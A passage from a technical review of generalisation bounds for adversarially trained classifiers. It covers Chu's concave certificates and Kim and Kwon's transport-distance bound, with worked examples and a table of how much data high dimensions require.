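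The method could in principle cover adversarial training, but the verifier would have to bound the gradient at the attacked inputs. This gradient can jump when the best attack changes. The intervals would have to include both sides of every possible jump, so they would probably widen quickly as ε grows.

### A budget for moving the data

Another approach treats the difference between the training sample and the population as if an attacker had caused it. *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) limits the average distance this attacker can move the data, rather than the distance it can move each example.

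For each training example, let Δ(t) be the largest increase in loss from moving that example by at most t. Chu takes the maximum of Δ(t) over the training examples at each t and finds the lowest concave function that is never below it. The value of this function at the budget is an upper bound on the increase in average loss.

Suppose the classifier gets every training example right, and the attacker must move each one by 0.5 to cause an error. Then Δ(t) is 0 below 0.5 and 1 from 0.5 on, and the lowest concave function above it is 2t up to a maximum of 1. With an average budget of 0.1, the bound is 20%. The attacker can reach this bound by moving a fifth of the examples by 0.5 and leaving the rest alone. If the limit of 0.1 applied to each example separately, there would be no errors.

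This certificate doesn't require the loss to be smooth or bounded, but one example can make it much worse. If a single correctly classified example is 0.01 from the boundary, the function becomes min(100t, 1), and the bound at a budget of 0.1 is 100%.

Calculating Δ exactly is often impractical for a deep network, so Chu derives a looser limit layer by layer. This needs only a formula for each layer and the norms of its weights, so it should take far less computation than the 45 billion network runs for smoothing. The limit is most useful for layers whose outputs level off. If the input to a sigmoid unit changes by 20, for example, its output changes by less than 1, while a limit based on the unit's steepest slope allows a change of 5. For linear and ReLU layers, Chu's limit is the same as the slope-based one, so for a ReLU network it is again a product of norms.

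Chu also bounds the difference between the adversarial and standard Rademacher complexities. For ReLU networks and a loss with slope at most 1, the bound is ε times the largest product of layer norms in the class. It has no separate factor for width or depth, but it doesn't shrink with more data. Like the constant in Tian and Mao's stability bound, it is only a limit on how much the attack can raise the loss on any example.

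In Chu's experiments, the difference between the two complexities did not grow sharply with depth, width or data dimension, though this isn't evidence about the train-test gap. In the regression experiment, the layer-by-layer bound was tighter than the usual bounds based on slopes or gradients.

Turning the certificate into a generalisation bound requires a budget at least as large as the distance between the sample and the population. In high dimensions, this distance shrinks like n^(−1/d). Chu gives the example of a network the size of GPT-3, with 96 layers of width 12,288 and a billion training examples. For this network, traditional Rademacher bounds contain a factor of about 365 for width and depth. Chu's bound replaces that factor with a distance proportional to n^(−1/d), which is 0.998 when d = 12,288. The new factor is smaller, but it is only 0.2% lower with a billion examples than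 with one.

### Transport distance and dimension

Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, prove a similar bound specifically for adversarial classification. They consider the classifier with the lowest adversarial risk on the sample, out of all possible classifiers and not just neural networks. What they call its generalisation error is its adversarial risk on the population minus the lowest risk any classifier could achieve there. They prove that

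generalisation error ≤ 2 · max(2, L) · W₁

Here W₁ is the transport distance, the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn the sample distribution into the population distribution. The constant L depends on the attacker's penalty for moving an input.

This excess risk is at most the sum of two terms: the trained classifier's robust train-test gap, and the amount by which the best classifier's risk on the sample exceeds its risk on the population. The same argument shows that each term, including the robust gap, is at most half of the bound on the excess risk.

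In one dimension, the expected transport distance shrinks like 1/√n, but from three dimensions upwards the guaranteed rate is n^(−1/d). If n points fill a region of dimension d, neighbouring points are about n^(−1/d) apart, so most of the population is at least roughly that far from the sample. Halving the bound then takes this many times as much data:

| Dimension | Increase in data |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
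| 3 | 8 |
| 10 | 1,024 |
| 784 (MNIST) | about 10²³⁶ |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | about 10⁹²⁵ |

Photographs don't fill the space of possible images, so Kim and Kwon also give a version of the bound based on the data's effective dimension. If that dimension were 30, halving the bound would still take about a billion times as much data. The bound must hold for every possible classifier, so it can't be tightened using the structure that lets real networks learn from far fewer images.

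The theorem also excludes the usual attacker, who can move an input anywhere within ε without penalty. It covers attackers whose gain in loss is reduced by a penalty such as (distance/ε)^q, with q > 1. Moving an input farther than ε never benefits such an attacker, because the penalty exceeds 1 and the loss can't rise by more than 1. For Euclidean distance, L = q/ε, so the bound falls as ε grows until L reaches 2. As q increases, the penalty approaches the usual fixed-radius limit, but L grows without bound.

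Kim and Kwon use three points on a plane, each from a different class, to show why no bound proportional to the transport distance can hold for a fixed radius. The attacker can move all three points to the same place, so even the best classifier is wrong two-thirds of the time. If one point starts slightly further away, the attacker can bring only the other two together, and the lowest possible risk drops to one third. An arbitrarily small change in the data can therefore halve the risk.

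The central limit theorems in the paper describe how the lowest adversarial risk on the sample varies. If the optimal solution of a related transport problem is unique, this risk is approximately Gaussian around its own mean, with a spread proportional to 1/√n in any dimension. But its mean is usually below the lowest risk on the population, because the classifier has adapted to the sample, and the theorem doesn't bound the difference. Kim and Kwon also prove a version centred on the population's risk, but only after adding random noise to both the sample and population inputs. An error bar from the first theorem would show how much the training risk varies between samples, but not how far it is below the risk on new data.
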